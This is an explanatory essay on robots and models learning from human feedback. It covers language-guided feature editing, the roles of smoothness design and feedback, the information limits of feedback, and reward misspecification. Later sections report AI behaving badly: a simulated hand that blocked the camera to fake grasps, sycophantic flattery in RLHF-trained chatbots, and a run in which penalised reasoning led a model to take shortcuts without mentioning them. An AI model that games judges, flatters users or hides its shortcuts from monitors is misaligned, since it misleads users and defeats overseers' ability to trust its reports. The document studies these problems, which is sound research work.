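There is some direct evidence for this. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that simple linear formulas can extract information about states and actions from these models' internal activity. Small adjustments to that activity also steered a robot's behaviour without retraining, in simulation and on real hardware. How well this worked varied with the model, dataset and feature.

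Language models can also supply a missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, which starts from a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. The model then widens the feature from laptops to electronic devices and removes features that no longer seem relevant. FLEX uses demonstrations to set the weight of each feature.

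The widening step matters because a robot can have a feature that is nearly right but too narrow. In tests on a small grid, scored from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (perfect), a rival method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX did better overall than the methods it was compared with, including in a study with a real robot and people's own wording.

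A person may no longer need to guide a robot arm away from a laptop ten times to teach it what "near the laptop" means. But *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that being able to read a feature from a model's activity doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. To test this, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the robot's actions change.

Even a feature that affects the robot's actions is useful for learning only if the robot connects the correction to it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem separately, using robots that already had all the relevant features. In one example, a driver steers a partly automated car away from traffic cones, which also takes it closer to a puddle. The car can measure its distance from both, but the movement of the wheel doesn't show which one the driver cared about. Ordinary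 updating changes the weights on both distances, so the car may learn to drive closer to puddles.

Their method also uses what the driver says. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model marks the cones as relevant and the puddle as irrelevant. The update rule then uses a separate α for each feature, large for relevant features and tiny for irrelevant ones. Suppose the steering changes closeness to the cones by −0.6 and closeness to the puddle by +0.5. With an α of about 1 for the cones and 0.01 for the puddle, the cone weight changes by about −0.6 and the puddle weight by about +0.005. The language model also estimates how far each weight should move, and the method relies more on that estimate when the driver's words are specific.

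In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned objective by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone. The robots had the same features in both conditions, so the improvement came from connecting each correction to the right feature.

Words can also be unclear, and a demonstration can help clarify them. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person demonstrates how a robot should carry coffee past a laptop and a human, and says only "stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. If the demonstration detours around the laptop, the model infers that "stay away" refers to the laptop.

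Larger models may even make misunderstandings harder to detect. The robot that lowered its cup had so few features that every objective it could represent explained a sideways push poorly. In a model with thousands of features, almost any push is an efficient way to change some combination of them, so a wrong explanation can fit the push perfectly. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for robots that can represent many objectives, and say they need more corrections, from more varied situations. If the laptop stands beside a cup one day and a vase the next, and the person pushes the arm away both times, neither the cup nor the vase can explain both pushes.

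## Smooth motion from jerky demonstrations: feedback or design?

Much of a robot's improvement can come from its design, even if it interprets every correction properly. Every learner has an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to learn some behaviours over others when the data fit several. If an arm that learned from jerky demonstrations carries cups smoothly after a week of corrections, the corrections may have taught it to move smoothly, or its design may have smoothed the motion without them.

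Smoothness is a good test case because teachers often want it, anyone with a log of the motion can measure it, and designers have many ways to build it in.

### Jerk, roughness and a free improvement

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A standing bus passenger can lean into steady acceleration but stumbles when it changes suddenly. High jerk makes a robot arm vibrate and wears out its joints.

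For positions recorded at equal time intervals, a simpler roughness score is often enough. At each point except the first and last, calculate the second difference

x(next) − 2x(now) + x(previous)

which is how much the step length changes there. Then square these numbers and add them up. Strictly, this penalises acceleration, and a measure of jerk would use third differences, but both pick out jitter.

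Suppose a teacher twice moves an arm four centimetres in four steps, with a slightly unsteady hand.

| Path | Second differences | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration: 0, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4 | −1.5, 2, −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Second demonstration: 0, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4 | 1.5, −2, 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Their average: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A learner that minimises squared error will output the average of the demonstrations, which is smooth. Its motion can therefore be smooth without feedback, even if every demonstration was jerky. Someone who compared only the demonstrations with the final motion might credit the smoothness to feedback given in between.

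The two jitters cancel exactly here only by luck. If each demonstration of a steady movement has its own random jitter, averaging n of them divides the expected roughness by n, so the average of ten demonstrations as rough as these would have a roughness of about 0.85. But if a sticky joint makes every demonstration follow the first path, the average is that same path and still has a roughness of 8.5, so more demonstrations won't help and something else has to remove the jitter.

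Averaging can smooth corrections as well. Jevtić, Colomé and colleagues (2017), in *Robot motion adaptation through user intervention and reinforcement learning*, had a person with no robotics experience steer an arm around two bottles with hand gestures. The software aligned 5 to 20 of these corrected runs in time and averaged them, giving more weight to runs that were short and knocked nothing over. The user's corrections produced the detour. The weighting ignored smoothness, but averaging the runs also evened out noise from the camera and the robot's controller, so at least some of the smoothness came from the averaging.

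Differences in speed make smoothness harder to compare. Following the same path in half the time multiplies jerk by eight, so a robot can lower its average jerk by moving more slowly. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* therefore rejects most jerk-based measures and accepts only those that adjust for a movement's duration and peak speed. Many robotics papers still report plain averages, which are safest to compare when the robots take about the same time.

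### Editing the motion itself

The most direct way to remove jitter that the demonstrations share is for the teacher to correct the path. Moving the three middle points of the first demonstration by −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 gives the smooth path. All the smoothness then comes from the teacher, because the designer provides only a way to enter the changes.

Doing this for a path with hundreds of points would be tedious. An engineer could instead write an advice-operator called "smoother", which replaces each middle point with the average of itself and its two neighbours. One application turns the first demonstration into (0, 1, 2.17, 3, 4) and cuts its roughness from 8.5 to 0.17. The teacher then decides where to apply the engineer's definition of "smoother".

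Corrections can also make a path rougher. If the robot plans to follow (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and someone pushes the middle point up by 1, the path becomes (0, 1, 3, 3, 4), which scores 6. Spreading the push to the neighbouring points gives (0, 1.5, 3, 3.5, 4), which scores 1.

Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a method that spreads pushes in this way. When a person pushes the robot, the software bends the next stretch of its planned path. It chooses the bend that goes furthest in the direction of the push for the least squared jerk, while keeping the robot's position and speed unchanged at both ends. The answer always has the same form:

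change to the path = μ × δ × f × H

Here f is the force of the push, δ is the time between points on the path, μ sets how easily the path bends, and H is a smooth hump that the software calculates in advance. The force changes only the size and direction of the hump, however abruptly the person pushes.

Ten people tried this with a robot attached to the wrist. The robot moved a cursor around a circle, and they had to push the cursor clear of two obstacles the robot had no information about. For comparison, they did the same task with a controller that gave way to pushes but never changed its plan. Each person had 50 practice laps with each controller.

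| Measure | Plan stays fixed | Plan bends |
|---|---|---|
| Average torque per lap | 4.64 Nm | 2.25 Nm |
| Share of time spent pushing | 57.9% | 20.8% |
| Smoothness (closer to zero is smoother) | −2.91 | −2.66 |
| Share of time touching an obstacle | 0.71% | 1.41% |

The differences in effort and smoothness were statistically significant, but the difference in collisions was not. The same people pushed in both conditions, so the extra smoothness came from how the software used their pushes. The designers had chosen the shape of each correction, and the people pushing set its timing, direction and strength.

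However, this method would not fix a jerky demonstration, because it penalises jerk only in the change to the path. Any jitter in the original path would remain after the correction. Losey and O'Malley assumed that the original path was already smooth. People also couldn't use pushes to change how long the whole movement took.

### Learning that smoothness matters

A teacher who can't fix a path may still be able to say which of two paths is better. Let the learner score each path as −w × roughness, where w is a weight it has to learn. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance that the teacher prefers the smooth path to one of the jerky demonstrations:

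P = 1 / (1 + exp(−8.5w))

With w at 0.5, P is about 0.99. If w starts at zero, the learner rates the two paths equally, so P is 0.5. Suppose the teacher picks the smooth path and the learner takes a step of size 0.1 along the slope of log P. That slope is 8.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.25, so w rises to 0.425 and P to 0.97. After this one choice, the learner prefers smooth motion, and it can apply that preference to paths the teacher has never seen.

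The teacher supplied only one bit, though. The designer had already defined roughness and put it in the score, and something had to produce a smooth path for the teacher to choose. Both jerky demonstrations score 8.5, so comparing them would leave w at zero whichever one the teacher picked.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) used this approach for household chores and grocery checkout. One of their examples is a robot that should carry a glass of water upright and "without jerks". A planning program samples many possible paths, and the robot ranks them by a weighted sum of features that engineers designed. The user looks down the ranking on a touchscreen and clicks the first path better than the top one, or moves a single bad point on the path. The robot then adjusts its weights.

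Users trained the robots in a few minutes, and what they taught carried over to new tasks. They could teach by improving slightly on the robot's suggestion, without ever demonstrating an ideal path. But they could rank only the paths the planner suggested, and the features determined what the robot could learn from each click.

### People teaching a robot its pace

Experiments on motion preferences have dealt with speed more often than with smoothness. Avaei (2021), in *Learning Human Preferences for Motion Planning in Robotic Manipulation*, asked 14 people to teach a robot arm how to move tomatoes past an obstacle. Each person guided the arm along a path they liked, then pushed it along a straight line at the speed they liked. The robot learned weights for its height, its distance from the obstacle, the side it passed on, and its speed near the obstacle and far from it. It then planned its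 own motions for two further tasks.

Most participants were satisfied with the robot's first attempt at each new task. They had spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the arm, and they gave the robot high ratings for understanding their preferences. Most wanted a steady medium speed, but at least one wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there. This part of the study had no comparison robot, so it is hard to know how much of the approval was due to the robot's learning. A robot that always moved at medium speed might also have pleased most of these people.

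None of the features measured smoothness, so users could not have asked for more or less of it. The arm moved smoothly for everyone because a standard program joined the points on its path with curves that minimise acceleration. If a user had demonstrated a path with a shaky hand and then watched the arm repeat it smoothly, they might have thought they had taught it well.

In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), users ranked sets of robot motions, such as quick and cautious ways of handing over an object. The software used each ranking to search for new motions, and its suggestions matched people's preferences better than those of earlier methods. Here too, the rankings guide the search, but the designers choose the space of possible motions.

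Preferences can take a robot's motion well outside the range of its demonstrations. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started with a vision-language-action model that had learned to put a cube on a plate from 100 demonstrations. In each round, the robot made 30 attempts, and the software trained the model separately on the preferred attempts and on all the successful ones. After five rounds in which quicker attempts were preferred, the average time had fallen from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and the robot still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

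The software exaggerates the difference between preferred and ordinary attempts. Roughly, it moves the robot according to

ordinary + 5 × (preferred − ordinary)

If ordinary attempts averaged 10 centimetres per second and preferred ones 11, this method would aim for 15. In simulated tests with the same number of preference labels, a policy that only imitated the preferred attempts barely changed. So the same amount of feedback can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the design.

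Another test used simulated demonstrations in which a robot lifted a bowl to between 12.5 and 17.5 centimetres. After several rounds of feedback favouring higher lifts, the robot reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. When the demonstrations covered only 14 to 16 centimetres, it reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time. A program ranked the attempts by height, so the feedback was unusually consistent.

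Nothing in the robot's design favoured high lifts over low ones, so the feedback must have determined the direction of the change. The design and the variety in the demonstrations affected how far the robot's behaviour could change. This argument is much harder to make about smoothness, because so many designs favour smooth motion from the start.

Preferences about pace can also conflict with smoothness. Going from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds along the same path, with every part sped up equally, would multiply jerk by about six. A robot can avoid this increase if it saves time by cutting out pauses, but a teacher who rewards only speed does nothing to discourage jolts.

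### Building smoothness in

A designer can also make jitter impossible, or at least penalize it. For example, if a learner can draw only straight lines and every demonstration follows the first jerky path, the line that fits best is (0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1), which has a roughness of zero. The learner has removed jitter that all its demonstrations shared, without a teacher's involvement, but it would also straighten a deliberate swerve around a vase.

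Movement primitives are a more flexible version of this idea. In one common form, the learner builds each motion by adding a few smooth, overlapping humps and chooses only their heights. Splines, which are short curves joined smoothly, have a similar effect.

Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*, measured the effect of this change alone. Many current robot policies predict a chunk of future commands at once. In this study, each chunk covered one second, or 50 commands per joint. Predicting ahead encourages consistent motion, but it does not ensure that neighbouring commands line up, and a new chunk may start some distance from where the last one ended.

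The researchers trained policies on the same demonstrations to predict either the 50 commands or the heights of ten humps. They also tried two ways of joining chunks. Blending fades from the old chunk to the new one, while anchoring adjusts the new chunk to start close to the last command. The table gives results for a policy called ACT on a real robot that had to pass an object from one arm to the other. Lower numbers are better for every measure except success.

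| Version | Jerk within chunks | Jerk at joins | Vibration of the arm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commands | 280 | 925 | 7.1 | 80% |
| Plain commands, blended | 251 | 285 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Humps | 19 | 758 | 6.3 | 73% |
| Humps, blended | 21 | 28 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Humps, anchored | 20 | 127 | 5.4 | 83% |

Each success rate comes from 30 attempts, so the differences between them may be chance. Using humps cut jerk within chunks by more than 90% without any feedback, which is far too large a drop to be chance. But the arm vibrated only slightly less until the researchers also smoothed the joins between chunks, so the motion is worth measuring as well as the commands.

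A designer can set the smoothness by choosing the number of humps. In a separate test on the same task, jerk within chunks was 4.8 with five humps, 19.0 with ten and 57.1 with twenty. Fewer humps also limit how quickly the robot can change direction, so it might never learn a sudden flick of the wrist, however much feedback a teacher gave.

Blending gave the smoothest joins, but it can fail when the two chunks take different routes. If the old chunk goes left around a vase and the new one goes right, the blend may hit the vase. Nomura and colleagues point out that nearly all their demonstrations of each task used the same method, so this problem could not show up.

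Other current methods leave the policy unchanged and smooth its commands just before the robot carries them out. *GROOVE* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this by minimising the commands' squared second differences, a measure much like the roughness score. Because each command is a small change in position, this penalises jerk. Small edits to the commands add up, so the smoothed path could drift away from the object. *GROOVE* therefore keeps every point within a small box around the original path, and shrinks the boxes when the gripper is about to open or close.

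In simulation, smoothing reduced jerk in the hand's position by 33% and in its rotation by 43%, with a success rate of 95.75%, compared with 93.75% without smoothing. On a real arm, the reductions were 16% and 19%. *SEAM* (2026) adjusts each chunk while the policy is generating it, which cut the mismatch between chunks by 27% without lowering success. *ODEAction* (2026) has the policy develop its actions continuously instead of in separate chunks. It reports that tasks with larger gains in continuity generally had larger gains in success, which suggests that smoother motion may help the robot complete its tasks.

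Built-in smoothness can also help a robot find new behaviour. When Jevtić and colleagues had the arm search for a way around the bottles by itself, adding random noise to each point of its path failed. If a detour needs 20 neighbouring points to move to the same side, and noise moves each one left or right independently, they will all move the same way about once in 500,000 attempts. Movement primitives make detours likely enough to find because they shift neighbouring points together. With them, and 20 attempts per round, the search succeeded in 75% of simulations. It succeeded in all of them when it started from a path based on five or more of the user's corrected runs, which showed roughly where to look.

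### When the designer writes the score

Feedback can also make motion less smooth. In *SmoothVLA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the OpenVLA robot model on simulated tasks. After imitation training, its average jerk was 0.374 metres per second cubed. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success raised this to 0.402. The researchers attribute the increase to the random variation that such training relies on, since a reward for success alone does not discourage the resulting jitter.

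They then changed the reward to

success × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attempt still earns nothing, however graceful it is, but among successful attempts the new reward favours the smoothest. This reduced jerk by 13.8% compared with the plain reward and by 4.5% compared with imitation.

This could be called reward feedback, because the learner receives a score after each attempt and has to find smoother motions itself, or design, because engineers wrote the jerk term before training and no person watched the robot. The experiment shows that scores can reduce jerk even when nothing forces the policy's output to be smooth. Whether a person's scores would work as well depends on whether people can see a difference of a few per cent.

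### An experiment that would separate them

To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter would train the same learner with and without it, and leave out everything that favours smoothness. That means no movement primitives, roughness penalty, blending or filter in the motor controller. The demonstrations would all have to share the same jitter, or averaging could remove it. Repeating the comparison with a learner that has smoothness built in would show how much the design contributes. Here are some invented roughness scores for the four groups:

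| Learner | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in smoothness | 8.5 | 2 |
| Movement primitives | 1 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, feedback alone could remove most of the roughness, reducing it by 6.5. But in a robot that already used movement primitives, feedback would reduce roughness by only 0.5. A team that tested only that robot and compared it with its demonstrations would see roughness fall from 8.5 to 0.5, and might credit the whole reduction to the teacher's feedback.

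Each study above fills in part of such a table. Nomura and colleagues changed the design and gave no feedback, Losey and O'Malley changed the design while people kept pushing, and SmoothVLA changed the score but used no human teacher. None varied a person's feedback about smoothness while keeping everything else the same.

The groups without feedback would still need the same amount of practice, since practice alone can change how a robot moves. One solution is to give them random preferences. The robots should also take equally long over the task, or the experimenter should use a measure that adjusts for speed.

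A further test would be to ask half the teachers to train the robot for jerky motion instead of smooth. Shaking salt from a cellar requires jerky motion, and a robot with a strong built-in preference for smoothness will be bad at it. If the robot becomes smoother for one group and jerkier for the other, its design can't explain both changes.

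## Does the learner acquire the behaviour the teacher meant?

Feedback can teach a learner behaviour that goes well beyond its demonstrations but isn't what the teacher wanted. One reason is that a teacher's signals contain far less information than the behaviour they are supposed to produce. Another is that training rewards whatever the teacher approves of, and teachers can misjudge what they see.

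### How much a signal can specify

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone comparing two attempts has two options, while someone pushing a robot arm has as many as there are ways to displace it. Choosing among n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits, so the number of options limits how much one piece of feedback can convey.

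A comparison conveys at most one bit. If a person can push each joint of a seven-joint robot arm to any of eight distinguishable positions, there are 8⁷, or about two million, possible corrections, so a single correction can convey up to 21 bits.

Real feedback conveys less information than these maximums. Christiano and his co-authors assumed that one answer in ten was random, which would make about one in 20 wrong. At that error rate, a comparison conveys at most 0.71 bits, so the 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip conveyed no more than about 640 bits. A correction can lose even more. If the person cared about only one of the seven joints and the other six happened to move with it, 18 of the 21 bits are unrelated to what the person wanted.

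*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) draws a similar contrast for language models. A yes-or-no reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded. A demonstration contains much more information, only a fraction of which matters for the task.

A few hundred bits are still plenty for choosing a goal. If a goal consists of weights on six features, each with eight possible levels, there are about 262,000 goals, and 18 bits identify one of them. Each comparison between two attempts rules out the goals under which the rejected attempt would have scored higher. If every comparison ruled out half of the remaining goals, 18 comparisons would be enough.

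Specifying the motion takes far more information. A controller that sends each of seven joints 50 commands a second, with eight possible levels for each command, needs 7 × 50 × 3 = 1,050 bits for every second of movement, or more than 5,000 for a five-second reach. As with the backflip, the learner has to get the rest from practice, helped by whatever it already knows from demonstrations. If several motions achieve the goal equally well, what the teacher conveyed doesn't determine which one the learner will use.

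The 18 bits also only distinguish between goals on the list. They don't help a robot that lacks the relevant feature, like the one that interpreted a push away from a laptop as a request to carry cups lower.

Corrections can leave the teacher's goal ambiguous, however many the teacher gives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they leave more ambiguity than comparisons between any two attempts, because a corrected path always starts from the same situation as the original. Suppose a robot carries coffee, starting some runs with a full cup and others with an empty one. Corrections can teach it how to carry each cup, but the original and corrected paths start with the same amount of coffee, so the difference between them doesn't show how much that amount matters. If the robot later has to fill the cup itself, the corrections won't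 have shown whether a full cup with a small spill is better than an empty one carried perfectly. The teacher can settle that by comparing a run that starts with a full cup to one that starts with an empty cup.

### The hand in front of the object

In 2017, the researchers who taught Hopper its backflip also used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. OpenAI reported that the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene and couldn't tell this from a real grasp.

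If a clip of fingers closed around a ball looks identical to a clip of fingers hovering 20 centimetres in front of the ball, a person's choices between the two contain no information about depth, no matter how many choices the person makes. A reward model fitted to those choices will give both attempts the same score.

When real and false grasps earn the same score, training can still produce far more false ones, because blocking the view is easier than making the precise contact a real grasp needs. Suppose the base policy grasps the ball in 0.1% of attempts and blocks the view in 5%, and the reward is 1 for both and 0 for everything else. With β at 0.1, the formula for training with a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by about 22,000 before normalisation. After training, about 98% of attempts block the view and 2% grasp the ball, but nearly all of them look like successes to the person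 watching.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Training made the hand more likely to repeat whatever won approval, and the people giving approval could see only part of what it did.

### Approval and flattery

People who judge a language model's answer can tell at once whether it agrees with them, even if they don't know whether it is true. Training on their judgements can therefore teach the model to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy, particularly when a model endorses something it should have corrected.

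The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings may therefore not be the only cause.

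Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went by the users' response. It therefore checked the model with the same kind of judgement that had probably helped cause the problem. A user who gives a thumbs-up straight after reading a reply is rating how it felt to read, and may not find out for weeks whether the advice was any good.

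Such users may not be making a mistake, though. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and then picked one to continue with. 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice. Their choices may have reflected what they enjoyed, but those choices are a poor guide for a company that also wants its model to tell people when they are wrong.

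*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the KL-penalty formula to work out when training on human preferences makes flattery more common. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement over correction by 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 3%. Even when agreement scores higher, a model that started out agreeing only 0.1% of the time would reach just 0.7%, so training adds little flattery to a model that is already confident of the facts.

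A reward can favour honesty on average and still produce flattery. Suppose every correction scores 0.5. One in every hundred agreeing answers is especially charming and scores 3, and the rest score 0. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 15%. Lowering β to 0.25 lets training move the model further, and agreement rises to 98%, nearly all of it the charming kind.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more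 often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

The human choices behind such rewards favour agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three public collections of these choices. The choices in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers paid by Anthropic, those in Chatbot Arena from votes by ordinary users, and those in Community Alignment from people recruited in five countries to study differences in values. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

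| Collection | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the less agreeable answer | Gap | Gap when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gaps were often largest where the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. The important exception is Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4, which would reward a model for supporting users who are in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so they can't show how much flattery each collection would produce.

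In tests of 14 released models with messages designed to invite flattery, the share of answers that agreed when they shouldn't have ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so heavy flattery is evidently avoidable. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user before the message raised the share by about 7 percentage points on average, without any further training. Some of the flattery people meet in practice may therefore come from what a model has been told about them rather than from feedback.

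An earlier paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also compared models with human advisers. The 11 models it tested endorsed the actions of people seeking personal advice 47% more often than the humans did. The human advice came from professional columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

Training can also widen the gap between what a judge sees and what a model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

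### What helps, and how far

The simplest remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training, so that they can reject a new unintended behaviour, such as the Pong learner's very long rallies, when it appears.

But new feedback corrects a trick only if the raters can see it. The false grasp could have won every new comparison. The software might not have shown raters those clips at all, because it picked the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and models fitted to the same mistaken choices can agree. ChatGPT's users constantly supply new ratings, and OpenAI thinks those ratings probably amplified the model's flattery.

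Teachers can also give more informative feedback. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) asked people questions about features as well as which of two robot paths they preferred. In simulation and with real users, the robots learned faster and matched people's preferences better than with comparisons alone. For language models, *SRPO* (2026) points out that a reward at the end of a task conveys the same few bits however long the task is, while feedback on every word or word fragment conveys more as the answer gets longer. It reports that methods with this detailed feedback need 10 to 100 times fewer training steps to reach the same performance.

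A more detailed correction doesn't fix a teacher's mistaken judgement. A teacher who works from the flat image might steer the hand to a spot in front of the ball as readily as they would approve of finding it there. A teacher guiding a real hand would notice whether the fingers touched anything. The improvement would come more from what the teacher could observe than from the detail in the correction.

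OpenAI's researchers fixed the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This kind of repair takes little work once somebody knows what information the judge lacks, and Casper and colleagues class a partial view as a tractable problem.

They consider two other problems fundamental: people can be misled, and people judge difficult work badly even when they can see all of it. In a study they cite, people with unlimited time to check a language model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. White lines wouldn't have helped, since the errors were already visible.

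A company could instead penalise flattery directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from making it more common. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 65%, a one-point penalty brings it back to 20%, its level before training, but no lower. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery, but they haven't tested their own version. The penalty also requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn agreeable phrasings that the detector misses.

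Replacing human judges with a language model does not solve the problem, because the model can also favour flattery without anyone having asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model on an AI judge's scores, using guides for 20 values they had picked as likely to cause trouble. Those copies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on guides for the opposite values. The difference is modest, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

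### Missing behaviour and misjudged behaviour

When a robot hand still isn't grasping the ball after a week of feedback, it may never produce a real grasp within a practical number of attempts, leaving no grasp for the feedback to reinforce. The engineer can provide a demonstration, start the hand in an easier position or reward separate steps.

The hand may also grasp the ball now and then without the teacher rating those attempts above false grasps. This limits what feedback can control, and more practice won't overcome it. If 0.1% of attempts are real grasps and 5% only look like grasps because the view is blocked, an apparent success has a 98% chance of being false, whether the hand has made a hundred attempts or a million.

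In simulation, an engineer can find out which limit applies by recording whether the fingers touch the ball, which the teacher couldn't see. If ten of 10,000 attempts before training were real grasps, the teacher needs a better view. If none were, the learner probably needs help finding a grasp.

Flattery about plain facts looks largely like a failure of control. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI system under conversational pressure answered 59.6% of factual questions accurately, while a version set to be objective answered 81.9% accurately. The system could evidently give many of the right answers but lacked a reason to stick to them.

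Feedback can also produce new behaviour while giving the teacher little control over what that behaviour is. The false grasp was as new as the backflip, since nobody demonstrated it or asked for it. Mathematical proofs are safer to reward because experts or a program can check every step, so a model can go far beyond human examples with little risk that its work only looks right. Most household tasks have no such check. If an engineer only wanted the can next to the pot, the robot that pushed it there did the job. But if the can is open and full of soup, pushing it may be a mistake, and a reward that depends only on where the can ends up will never correct it.
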